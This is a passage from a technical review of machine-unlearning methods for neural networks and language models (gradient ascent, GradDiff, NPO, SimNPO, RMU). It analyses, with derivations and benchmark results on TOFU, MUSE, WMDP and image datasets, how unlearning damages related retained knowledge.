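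They do not test NPO, but its adaptive weight fits into the same equation. In this example, multiplying the ascent term by W makes c equal to 2 − W. Retraining corresponds to a weight of zero because it ignores the forgotten examples. Whenever W exceeds 0.5, the solution is further from the retrained coefficient than the original model is. With β at 0.1, the loss on the forgotten examples rises so little that W stays above 0.99, and the coefficient settles at 0.569. With β at 1, it settles at 0.581. NPO therefore also moves this model in the wrong direction, and the weight does not prevent this because the damage occurs before the model has forgotten much.

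Training further on the retain set would repair this model because its loss has only one minimum. A second example in the paper shows that further training does not always repair a model. A two-parameter network classifies 14 points at four positions along a line. From left to right, there are five negative points, four positive, one negative and four positive. The best boundary misclassifies only the lone negative point. The network must then forget two of the four positive points at the far right. Retraining without them keeps the same boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly.

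Under descent-ascent, however, the ascent on the two forgotten points cancels the descent on the two that remain at the same position. The network then learns a boundary that fits the other ten points but misclassifies these two. This boundary is also a local minimum of the retain loss, so later training on the retain set may not escape it. A smaller ascent weight would fix this case, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that one can build a similar counterexample for any fixed ratio of the two step sizes. NPO's ratio is not fixed, so we cannot tell from their remark whether NPO would avoid this failure.

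The experiments used gradient ascent and descent-ascent on image classifiers. For each forget set, they compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it. The hardest forget sets contained the images with the most influence on the model's predictions, and no run showed any sign of unlearning them. With random images, some gradient-ascent runs came closer to the retrained models on the forget set but considerably damaged the model elsewhere. For one structured set, which made up 0.2% of the data, some descent-ascent runs succeeded with about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

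Random forget sets were not the hardest to unlearn, even though they resemble the retain set most closely in overall distribution. The kind of dependence between the two sets must therefore matter as well as the amount. The paper does not identify which kinds are most harmful.

### Which retained examples suffer

A linear regression model predicts the dot product of an input x and the model's parameters θ. As in the simple classifier described earlier, gradient ascent on one forgotten input x_f changes the prediction for a retained input x_r in proportion to x_r·x_f. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that the gap between the unlearned and retrained models is therefore concentrated on retained inputs that point in a similar direction to x_f.

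A retain loss changes this pattern. Zhao and colleagues, whose condition for GradDiff to have a minimum appeared earlier, describe the new pattern with two *leverage matrices*. Let X_f and X_r be tables of the forget and retain inputs, with one example per row, and let n be the total number of examples. H_r is the curvature of the retain loss, which measures how strongly the retain data resist movement in each direction. Then

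K_ff = X_f H_r⁻¹ X_fᵀ

K_rf = X_r H_r⁻¹ X_fᵀ

K_ff, the *forget self-leverage*, is large for a forgotten example that points in a direction the retain data hardly cover. K_rf, the *retain cross-leverage*, measures how much an update on the forget set changes retained outputs.

Dividing by the curvature makes a large difference. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the forgotten input is (1, 1). Two retained inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), have dot products with it of 1 and 1.1, so pure gradient ascent damages them almost equally. But their cross-leverages are 0.1 and 1.1. The first input overlaps with the forgotten one only in a direction that many retained examples constrain. The second also overlaps slightly in a direction that few retained examples cover, and this causes most of its damage. In a language model, this would suggest that rare facts related to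 the forget set are at greater risk than common ones.

### The output gaps of GradDiff and NPO

Let e_f be the retrained model's errors on the forget set, and let ρ be the weight of the ascent term, as before. Zhao and colleagues derive the gap between an unlearned model's outputs and the retrained model's on any set of inputs X_a. With K_af = X_a H_r⁻¹ X_fᵀ, the gaps are:

GradDiff: (ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n)K_ff)⁻¹ e_f

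NPO: (ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n)W K_ff)⁻¹ W e_f

I is the identity matrix, and W now has one adaptive weight per forget example on its diagonal. Each formula starts with the retrained model's errors, amplifies them by an amount that depends on self-leverage, and maps them to the outputs through K_af. Replacing K_af with K_rf gives the damage to the retain set.

With several forget examples, the earlier condition for GradDiff to have a minimum requires (ρ/n) times the largest eigenvalue of K_ff to be below 1. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the forget examples reinforce one another in a particular direction, so a forget set of many similar examples can break the condition even if each example alone would satisfy it.

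With one forget example, the matrices become ordinary numbers. If s = (ρ/n)K_ff, the amplification is 1/(1 − s) for GradDiff and W/(1 − sW) for NPO.

| s | GradDiff | NPO with W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | No minimum | 2 |
| 2 | No minimum | No minimum |

At s = 0.9, GradDiff multiplies the retrained model's error by 10, while NPO multiplies it by 0.91 (0.5/0.55). NPO also has a minimum at s = 1.5, where GradDiff has none. If the weight falls during training, NPO can therefore converge in cases where GradDiff diverges.

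The contrast between NPO and GradDiff depends on how the NPO loss is defined. Zhao and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, so their weight starts at 0.5. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the weight starts at 1, so NPO initially has the same amplification as GradDiff. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the model has partly forgotten the example. The two definitions agree once ρ is adjusted, but at the same ρ, NPO compares more favourably under Zhao and colleagues' definition.

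With one forget example, NPO amplifies the damage less than GradDiff but distributes it in the same proportions. Suppose (ρ/n)K_rf is 0.3 for a retained example, s is 0.9 and the retrained model's error is 1. GradDiff's gap is then 9 on the forgotten example and 3 on the retained one, while NPO's gaps are 0.82 and 0.27. The forgotten example's gap is three times the retained example's under both methods, so the weight has again scaled the two effects together. With several forget examples, the weights change the mix here too.

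In this setting, however, scaling both effects down is an improvement. The gaps measure distance from the retrained model, and in linear regression, minimising the retain loss alone would lead to that model. Any update from the forget loss therefore overshoots, so a smaller update is better. A language model is different because its original parameters already fit the retain data well, so the retain loss changes them little. Most of the forgetting has to come from the forget loss, and weakening that loss also makes the model forget less.

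### Limits of the formula for NPO

The GradDiff formula is exact for linear regression. The NPO formula is an approximation even there, because it fixes the adaptive weights at their values for the retrained model, although they change at every step of training. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues replace each input with the gradients of the model's outputs and treat the network as nearly linear around the retrained model.

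This approximation was checked on MNIST digits and on a small classifier trained on fixed features of CIFAR-10 images. For NPO on MNIST, the predicted and actual gaps on the forget set correlated at 0.98. On the retain set, the correlation was 0.72 for random forget sets and 0.95 when the forget set was a whole digit. With plain dot products and equal weights instead, the retain-set correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.58. The sizes of the gaps were harder to predict, with relative errors of 0.25 to 0.84 across methods and datasets.

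These runs started at the retrained model and moved only slightly from it, but a real unlearning run starts at the original model. When Zhao and colleagues started GradDiff from the original model, it converged to a different solution, and the formula's predictions had almost no correlation with the actual gaps on the forget set. Their TOFU runs, which tested leverage scores on a language model, also ended far outside the range where the formula had worked. The formula is therefore better for identifying which examples are at risk than for predicting how much damage NPO will do.

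MNIST is also an easy test to pass. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn that it contains many near-duplicates, so the original and retrained models hardly differ on the forget set, and a method can appear to succeed by doing very little. This is less of a problem when the task is to forget a whole digit, because the retrained network has never seen that digit.

In a separate comparison that started from the original model, with β at 0.1, NPO's weights stayed nearly uniform and it behaved much like GradDiff with a different ρ. When the forget set changed from random images to a whole digit, the average gap on the retain set rose from 0.009 for both methods to 0.031 for GradDiff and 0.025 for NPO. The retrained model's error on the forget set grew 4.6-fold, while the estimates of self-leverage and cross-leverage grew only 1.6-fold and 1.3-fold, so the larger gap came mostly from the larger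 error.

That result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that similar data are harder to unlearn, because a whole digit resembles the retain set less than random images do. But Chen and colleagues require a fixed increase in the forget loss, which damages retain performance more when the two sets are similar. Zhao and colleagues instead measure distance from the retrained model, which predicts examples similar to the retain set well even without training on them, so little forgetting is needed. Similarity between the forget and retain sets therefore does the most harm when a developer requires more forgetting than retraining would produce.

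### Divergence speed and dependence

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage from ascent to how fast the parameters diverge, and their theorem shows that this divergence is far slower under NPO. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the damage to dependence between the forget and retain sets. Either problem can occur without the other. In the one-parameter model from the earlier sections, gradient ascent diverges even though there is no retain set. In the regression example above, descent-ascent settles at a finite coefficient of 0.567, but the result is still worse than doing nothing.

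The speed of the model's drift explains collapse better than the dependence between forget and retain data does. An unbounded loss can push the logits far enough to disrupt every answer, including those only slightly connected to the forget set. Dependence alone would not predict damage as uniform as plain gradient ascent caused on TOFU, though it helps explain how the drift reaches other answers.

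Dependence between the forget and retain data explains collateral damage better than how far the parameters have moved. On TOFU, GradDiff harmed knowledge of the retained authors, who are closest to the forget set, far more than knowledge of world facts. The distance the parameters moved cannot by itself explain that difference.

The evidence for NPO mostly concerns speed. The theorem has no retain set, and in the synthetic experiment with α = 0, forgetting at first improved performance on the retain set. In the regression example, by contrast, the forgotten and retained examples support the same rule, which is closer to the case of two TOFU biographies.

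The two explanations also imply different remedies. If speed were the whole problem, a larger β or a shorter run would solve it. If the problem is dependence, those changes reduce the damage mainly by reducing the forgetting, and a real improvement requires changing the update's direction or what it suppresses. Sondej and colleagues found that NPO had no advantage over GradDiff when compared at equal side effects, which tentatively supports dependence. A stronger test would vary β and the similarity of the forget and retain sets separately in a language model, and compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting.

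## Measured damage to related knowledge

If the theory in the previous section is right, unlearning should do the most harm to retained knowledge that resembles the forget set. TOFU can test this because its three sets of utility questions are progressively less related to the forgotten authors. In one run, Maini and colleagues used GradDiff to make Llama-2-7B unlearn 5% of the fictitious authors and tracked ROUGE scores during training. The score on retained fictitious authors fell almost as fast as the score on forgotten ones. The score on real authors also fell but stayed higher, while the score on world facts hardly changed. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign of *knowledge entanglement*.

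In this run, GradDiff's retain loss used at most 200 of the 3,800 retained questions in each pass. Maini and colleagues sampled one retained question for each forgotten one to keep the compute needed for unlearning proportional to the size of the forget set.

Similarity is one possible explanation for the pattern, and when the model learned the facts is another. It learned about the forgotten and retained authors in the same short fine-tuning run, but about real authors and the wider world in pre-training, and recently learned facts may be easier to disturb. However, knowledge of real authors was damaged more than knowledge of world facts, even though both came from pre-training, so similarity probably plays some part. The unlearning run used only GradDiff, since TOFU appeared before NPO.

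TOFU may also understate the problem, because each question concerns either a forgotten author or a retained one. *BLUR* (2025) points out that most benchmarks keep the two kinds of question far apart. Methods that look effective on such benchmarks can fail when a single prompt combines both kinds.

### Entanglement in image classifiers

To put a number on similarity, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an *entanglement score*. It uses each example's embedding, the list of numbers that the original model computes just before its final layer. If μ_R, μ_F and μ are the average embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the data, the score is

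(spread of the retain set around μ_R + spread of the forget set around μ_F) / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_F − μ)²]

where spread means the average squared distance. The score is high when the two sets are wide and their centres are close together. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, the sets are equally large, and each has a spread of 1. With centres at 0 and 2, the score is 2/1 = 2. With centres at 0 and 0.2, it is 2/0.01 = 200.

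They sorted the training images by distance from μ and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10 the sets had average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612, which they labelled low, medium and high entanglement. They then ran several unlearning methods on four combinations of dataset and network, and measured how far each result's accuracy was from a retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. To get a single score, they subtracted each of the three gaps from 1 and multiplied the results. For example, gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 give 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.84.

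Every method scored worse at high entanglement than at low entanglement. Methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images did especially badly. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label onto one image also pushes its close neighbours in the retain set towards that label. However, the combined measure does not separate damage to retained images from failure to forget. The forget sets also differed in how typical their images were, because the images were sorted by distance from the centre of the data.

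Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, measured the damage to closely related classes separately. They trained a ResNet-18 network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They then tried to make it forget aquarium fish while keeping the other four subclasses of "fish". The table shows percentage accuracy on test images for the original model and some of the unlearning methods. SalUn changes only the parameters that matter most for the forget set, GDR adjusts forget and retain gradients that conflict, and DELETE trains the model on modified versions of its own predictions.

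| Model | Aquarium fish | Other fish | The other 95 subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| GDR | 8.7 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

Average accuracy can hide this damage. With DELETE, accuracy over all 99 retained subclasses falls only from about 85% to 79%, but the model almost stops recognising other fish. The method in the last row, which treats the sibling subclasses separately from the rest of the retain set, avoids such damage, at least in this setting.

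Much of the damage comes from requiring more forgetting than retraining would produce. Cheng and colleagues aim to reduce accuracy on the forget set as far as possible. But a network retrained without any aquarium fish still classified 38% of the forgotten training images as fish, because it had learned what fish look like from the other four subclasses.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* measures damage against a retrained model. After gradient ascent on the digit 9 in MNIST, Dolgova and Stich found that accuracy fell furthest below the retrained model's on the digits whose representations were closest to those of 9. Training on random labels produced the same pattern. Asking for too much forgetting therefore doesn't explain all of the damage to neighbours.

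### Training models to be less entangled

Forget sets that differ in entanglement usually differ in other ways, such as how typical their examples are. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) avoided this problem by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was all the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an *adjacent* domain, and everything else formed the retain set.

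They controlled entanglement with selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feedforward part for biology. Training on biology articles updated only these reserved parameters. For a random 10% of the other articles, the reserved parameters were switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining 90% updated the whole network.

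The researchers applied this technique to the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. To check that it worked, they compared the models' final-layer representations of the three domains using three measures, including a version of the entanglement score described above. On all three measures, biology moved further from the retain set as the share of masked steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into three that were more entangled and three that were less.

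Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved parameters:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed, combines a retain loss with gradient ascent on the forget set. It multiplies each token's loss by p^α, where p is the token's current probability, so the pressure on a token eases as the model forgets it.
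- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. It doesn't use the forget set at all, and relies on the retain loss to preserve whatever should stay.
- RMU misdirects the model's activations on forget-set text, as described earlier, and holds its activations on retained text in place.

The experiment did not test NPO. The most similar method it tested was WGA, whose weight also falls during forgetting, but the experiment set α to 0.1. At that value, a token whose probability has dropped to 0.01 still has a weight of 0.63. NPO with β at 0.1 applies the same exponent to the probability of the whole answer, which falls much faster than that of a single token. The WGA results are therefore better evidence about GradDiff than about NPO.

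For each method, the researchers tried four to six settings and repeated every run with five random seeds. They compared the models at an equal amount of forgetting, defined as a 0.4 rise in loss on biology, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table shows how much more loss on the other two domains rose for the fully entangled model than for the less entangled ones.

| Method | Retain set | Adjacent domain |
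|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

RMU's fourfold difference is a ratio of very small numbers, since its retain losses were about a hundredth of WDR's, and one of its more entangled models did as well as the less entangled group. The WGA result is the clearest of the three, because the fully entangled model had the highest retain loss at every level of forgetting and the two groups did not overlap.

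Damage was greater in the adjacent domain than on the retain set because the domain's subjects are closest to biology and no method trained on its articles, so no loss term protected them. A result in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* suggests why a retain loss on other material may not be enough. For logistic regression with random labels on the forget set, training on the full retain set can restore the retrained model's predictions on the retain examples, but an error can remain on similar inputs outside that set. A developer who measures damage only on the examples used in the retain loss may therefore miss much of it.

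This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement inside a language model causes collateral damage rather than merely accompanying it. An important weakness is that selective gradient masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the network, and knowledge stored in one place may be easier to remove for that reason alone. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed properties other than entanglement. The five seeds varied only the unlearning, so each level of entanglement was tested on only one trained model.

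In grokking, a network that has long since fitted its training data suddenly becomes much better at handling new data. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) applied the same unlearning methods to image classifiers saved before and after grokking, and also tested a language model on a task like TOFU. It did not test NPO. Unlearning did less damage to the later checkpoints, whose forget and retain gradients were less similar.

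The size of that advantage is hard to judge from the final scores. With the SCRUB unlearning method, the later ResNet checkpoint finished 8 to 9 percentage points ahead in test accuracy, but it had started 7 points ahead, at 80.7% against 73.7%. Liang and Li do not recommend the approach for practical use because it makes training five to six times longer.

### Evidence on NPO in language models

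*PreUnlearn* tests NPO directly, on knowledge that models acquired in pre-training. Its 100 forget sets each contain 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics. Su, Shah and Le unlearned each set from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using gradient ascent, NPO or UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. They then measured the factor by which perplexity had increased on the forgotten passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about other topics.

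For all three methods and both models, the average increase in perplexity was largest on the forgotten passages, smaller on the same topic and smallest on other topics. Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied perplexity by 5.2, 3.8 and 2.4 respectively, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65 even on the forgotten passages. Damage under NPO therefore increases with similarity to the forgotten text, but these runs barely tested how severe it can become. Multiplying perplexity by 1.65 raises loss by 0.5 per token, and gradient ascent would also have done less damage if stopped at that point.

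Perplexity can rise without the model losing any facts, so the researchers also gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions about the passages. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on passages on the same topic and 2.9 on passages on other topics. The researchers did not repeat this check for NPO.

In a second direct test, Zhao and colleagues asked whether scores based on their leverage theory, described in the previous section, could identify before unlearning which individual retained questions would be harmed most. Calculating exact leverage for a language model requires too much computation, so they approximated it for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using about 5.6 million adapter parameters. They scored each retained TOFU question by its total leverage with the forget set.

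They then unlearned 1% or 5% of TOFU with GradDiff and NPO, and 5% with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the reference model. For 400 retained questions, they measured the gap between the unlearned model's loss and a retrained model's loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the score and this gap. The correlation is 1 if the two rank the questions identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The last column gives the correlation for a simpler predictor, either the original model's loss on the question or the length of that loss's gradient.

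| Method and task | Leverage score | Simple predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 1% | 0.41 | 0.49 (gradient) |
| GradDiff, 5% | 0.28 | 0.35 (loss) |
| NPO, 1% | 0.49 | 0.57 (gradient) |
| NPO, 5% | 0.26 | 0.23 (loss) |
| SimNPO, 5% | 0.32 | 0.49 (loss) |

All the correlations are well above chance. For NPO on the 1% task, the quarter of questions with the highest leverage scores had an average gap 3.7 times that of the lowest quarter, though on the 5% task the ratio was only 1.3. But the simple predictors, neither of which uses the forget set, did as well or better in four of the five cases. Questions that the original model answered less confidently, or that have large gradients, may be easy to disturb whatever the model is forgetting. This test therefore gives little support to the idea that similarity to the forget set determines which questions are damaged.

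*PreUnlearn* suggests the opposite. It trained regression models to predict damage before unlearning, and features that compared the two sets of passages, such as the distance between their average embeddings, were more useful than features of either set alone. The conflict may come from differences in the test material. The Wikipedia topics range widely, so similarity varies a lot between pairs. The 400 TOFU questions all concern invented authors with biographies in the same format, so there is much less variation for a similarity score to detect. The leverage scores are also rough approximations, and more accurate ones might predict damage better.

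The same TOFU runs show how much NPO damaged closely related knowledge. At the end of training, the KL divergence of the retrained model's predictions from the NPO model's on retained questions was 0.14 per token on the 1% task and 0.78 on the 5% task. For GradDiff, the figures were 0.69 and 1.18. NPO's side effects were therefore smaller, though still far from zero on the 5% task. NPO also ended closer to the retrained model on the forgotten questions, so it did not trade a worse match there for smaller side effects.

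### Collapse and similarity

None of these studies shows that full collapse becomes more likely under NPO as the forget and retain sets become more similar, and most could not have shown it. NPO changed the models in *PreUnlearn* too little. Wybitul and colleagues stopped each run soon after the loss on biology passed that of a model trained without biology, because any further rise would reflect general degradation. Lee and colleagues saw models collapse under plain NPO on MUSE, but they did not vary the similarity between the two sets.

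*RapidUn* (2025) varied the similarity between the forget set and the sample of retained text used during unlearning. As average similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75 (out of a maximum of 1), the baseline method's perplexity on clean text rose from 45.2 to 48.5. This 7% increase is a mild loss of ability, far short of collapse.

Unlearning can also severely damage closely related knowledge without causing collapse. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a classifier sorted photographs of celebrities into four classes by sex and by whether they were smiling. Using gradient ascent to unlearn part of one class reduced accuracy to zero on both the forgotten photographs and the rest of that class, but accuracy on the other three classes stayed at 91%.

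On TOFU, by contrast, the effect of distance disappeared when a model collapsed. In the runs where Maini and colleagues saw the scores for the different question sets fall together, the scores became extremely low and the model produced gibberish. Collapse during unlearning therefore brings the scores for the different sets together near zero, instead of separating them as collateral damage does.

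## Removing the reference model

The adaptive weight in NPO depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began, not on its starting or current value. Fan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure of progress and call the resulting fault *reference-model bias*. The paper, co-written by three of the four people who proposed NPO, appeared in October 2024 and at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and averages the log-probability over the length of the answer.

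### Reference-model bias

Suppose two answers of 50 tokens should both end at the retrained model's average log-probability, −1.9 per token. The original model gives the first answer a near-certain −0.01 per token and the second a much less likely −1.5. The first needs a log-ratio of about −94 to reach the target, but with β at 0.1, NPO's updates nearly stop before then, as shown earlier. The second needs only −20, but its weight there is still 0.24, so training pushes it further. NPO can therefore suppress the answers the original model found most likely too little, and those it already found unlikely too much.

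To test this, Fan and colleagues split the 200 questions of TOFU's 5% forget set in half. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the retain set and the first half only, then unlearned both halves.

| Measure | Original | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, strongly memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, weakly memorised half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

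NPO failed on the half the model had trained on and also lost more utility. The original model's score of 0.01 on the other half is odd, since the model had never seen those questions. Perhaps the halves shared authors, so training on one taught the model something about the other.

In the second comparison, Fan and colleagues sorted the same forget set by answer length and found that NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. They conclude that NPO wastes optimisation on long answers, which are easier to forget. This evidence is much weaker than the first comparison because, with 100 questions in each half, the scores correspond to gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 from the retrained model's distribution. The gaps differ by roughly two questions, and NPO easily passes the forget-quality test on both halves.

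Their theoretical argument about length is also incomplete. In a simplified model, they find that NPO changes the average log-probability per token by about

−(1/(β|y|)) log(1 + 2β|y|²t)

after training time t, where |y| is the number of tokens. They infer that NPO forgets long answers faster. This holds when β|y| is small, because a long answer has more tokens contributing to its gradient. But a long answer's log-ratio also falls faster, which reduces its weight sooner. With β at 0.01, halving each token's probability takes a 100-token answer about one seventh of the time it takes a 10-token answer. With β at 0.1, it takes the long answer ten times as long. A single β does treat short and long answers differently, but which of them NPO neglects depends on its value.

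The other fault appears at the start of training, when NPO is still gradient ascent and gives every answer a weight of 1, regardless of how easy the answer is to forget. On the 5% task, most weights were still close to 1 in the first epoch, and NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early epochs, a loss that a later fall in the weights does not reverse.

*LLM Ghostbusters* also criticises the frozen reference model for becoming stale over many epochs. This isn't obviously a fault, because unlearning is supposed to move the model away from its starting point, and a fixed record of that point is a reasonable comparison.

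### The SimNPO loss

Simply deleting the reference model from NPO's weight does not work. If π_ref is zero in 2π_θ^β/(π_θ^β + π_ref^β), the weight becomes the same constant for every answer, which is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead adapted simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a variant of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024. DPO scores an answer by β times its log-ratio, and SimPO scores it by β times its average log-probability per token. Writing A for that average,

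A = log π_θ(y|x) / |y|

the SimNPO loss replaces NPO's log-ratio R with A and subtracts a margin γ, which is zero or positive:

L_SimNPO(θ) = −(2/β) × average over the forget set of log σ(−βA − γ)

As with NPO, the loss has a second form:

L_SimNPO(θ) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + e^(βA + γ))

It approaches its lower bound of zero as A falls. Its derivative with respect to A is 2e^(βA + γ)/(1 + e^(βA + γ)), and A changes by 1/|y| for each unit of change in the whole answer's log-probability. The weight on the gradient-ascent step is therefore

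(1/|y|) × 2e^(βA + γ) / (1 + e^(βA + γ))

Suppose β is 2.5 and γ is zero. For an answer with an average log-probability A of −0.1, βA is −0.25 and e^(−0.25) is 0.779, so the weight is (2 × 0.779/1.779)/|y|, or 0.88/|y|. When A is −4, βA is −10 and e^(−10) is 0.000045, so the weight is 0.00009/|y|. The table lists the weight multiplied by |y| for two values of β. The second column is the token probability for each average.

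| Average log-probability A | Token probability | Weight × length, β = 2.5 | Weight × length, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.995 |
| −1.9 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.91 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.00009 | 0.80 |

The third row matches the retrained model on TOFU. With β at 2.5, SimNPO's updates have almost stopped by that point, wherever the answer started. This directly addresses uneven memorisation. In the example of the two 50-token answers, the vaguely known one starts with a weight of 0.046/|y|, about a twentieth of the other's. But β sets the stopping point without any information about the retrained model. If the retained data would still support an answer, as with a common phrase or a widely known fact, SimNPO keeps suppressing it at close to full strength.

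A positive margin γ delays the slowdown. With β at 2.5 and γ at 2, the average log-probability has to fall by a further γ/β = 0.8 before the weight falls to a given level. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a larger γ reduced utility at any fixed β, and forget quality was close to zero when γ was too large or β too small. They therefore set γ to zero by default.

As β approaches zero with no margin, the weight approaches 1/|y|, so SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with less weight on long answers. When combined with a retain loss, even this limiting case had much better forget quality than GradDiff on the 5% task. This suggests that dividing by length helps even without an adaptive weight.

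SimNPO corrects the early phase less than the paper suggests. TOFU's original model gives forget-set answers an average token probability of 0.99, so the first row of the table applies to nearly all of them. So SimNPO also starts as gradient ascent, except that it divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length. Among answers of equal length, its initial weights are about as uniform as NPO's.

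### The Markov-chain experiment

To control length and memorisation separately, Fan and colleagues trained a small four-layer GPT-2 model on random sequences of ten states. Retain sequences moved mostly among states 1 to 3, Forget1 sequences among states 4 to 6, and Forget2 sequences among states 7 to 9. Each step had a 20% chance of leaving the sequence's main group of states. Because they knew the true transition probabilities, they could measure both forgetting and damage as KL divergence from those probabilities.

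In the first test, Forget2 sequences had 5 steps and all the others had 20. By the time NPO had forgotten Forget2 as thoroughly as the retrained model, it had damaged retained behaviour more than SimNPO did. In the second test, all sequences had 20 steps, but the original training left out Forget2. At equal damage to retained behaviour, NPO produced a larger gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did.

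In the first test, grid search set β to 0.2 for NPO and 4 for SimNPO. SimNPO divides β by sequence length, so on the 20-step sequences both methods raise the sequence probability to the power 0.2. The exponents differ only on the short sequences, where SimNPO's is 0.8. The first test is therefore fairly good evidence for adjusting for length. In the second test, NPO's β was 1, five times SimNPO's exponent of 0.2, so the two losses differed in more than the reference model.

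### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

These are the main benchmark results for NPO and SimNPO, both with a retain loss.

| Measure | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%: forget quality | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5%: model utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 5%: ROUGE on retained authors | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| MUSE News: copying | 20.75 | 2.53 | 2.34 |
| MUSE News: forgotten facts | 33.32 | 56.93 | 44.84 |
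| MUSE News: privacy leakage | 0 | 108.91 | 72.93 |
| MUSE News: retained facts | 53.79 | 37.58 | 39.65 |
| MUSE Books: retained facts | 74.50 | 23.71 | 48.27 |

On TOFU's 5% task, both methods already match the retrained model closely. For a single run, forget-quality scores of 0.79 and 0.99 would correspond to gaps of about 0.065 and 0.045, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. SimNPO also leaves most of the collateral damage, since its ROUGE score on the retained authors is still little more than half the retrained model's. The benefit is clearer on the 10% task, where forget quality rose from 0.29 to 0.45 and model utility rose from 0.55 to 0.62, equal to the original model's.

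In the sample answers, the NPO model repeated itself and inserted German words, such as "Hinweis" ("note"), into English sentences, while the SimNPO model's answers were closer to the retrained model's. But when asked about the writing style of Raven Marais, an invented author, both models printed "running" over and over. SimNPO can therefore still break down on particular prompts even when its overall scores are high.

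On the news articles, SimNPO forgot more facts than NPO and kept slightly more of what it was meant to keep. Its privacy leakage score improved but remained poor at 72.93, which means an attack AUC of about 0.81 if the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, as in Lee and colleagues' runs. On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO doubled NPO's score on retained facts, the largest gain in the table. It also scored zero on copying and forgotten facts, well below the retrained model's 14.30 and 28.90. The paper gives SimNPO's privacy score on the books as −31.17 in its text and −19.82 in its table. Both are negative, so the model's loss on the books was still lower than a retrained model's would be.

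On WMDP, SimNPO had only a small advantage over NPO. Both methods reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 26%, about the level of guessing. SimNPO scored 48% on general knowledge (MMLU) and NPO 44%, compared with 59% before unlearning. RMU scored 57% on MMLU but left biology accuracy at 32%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both losses work by driving the model away from its original state, so some drop in utility is unavoidable, especially when the aim is to remove a general capability.

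They also tested relearning on TOFU by training the unlearned models for up to three epochs on a fifth of the forget set, either the 40 shortest answers or a random 40. SimNPO started with higher forget quality and lost it more slowly. With NPO, training on the shortest answers restored forgotten knowledge more effectively than training on random ones, while SimNPO resisted both about equally. This fits the claim that NPO unlearns short answers less thoroughly. It doesn't show that SimNPO erased the knowledge, because forget quality would decline somewhat even in a model retrained without the forget set and then taught the same answers.

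### Saturated weights on MNIST

Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation for SimNPO's behaviour. When they made their small network forget a whole MNIST digit, SimNPO's outputs ended much closer to the retrained network's than NPO's did. SimNPO's average gap was 0.009 on both the forget and retain sets, while NPO's was 0.032 on the forget set and 0.025 on the retain set.

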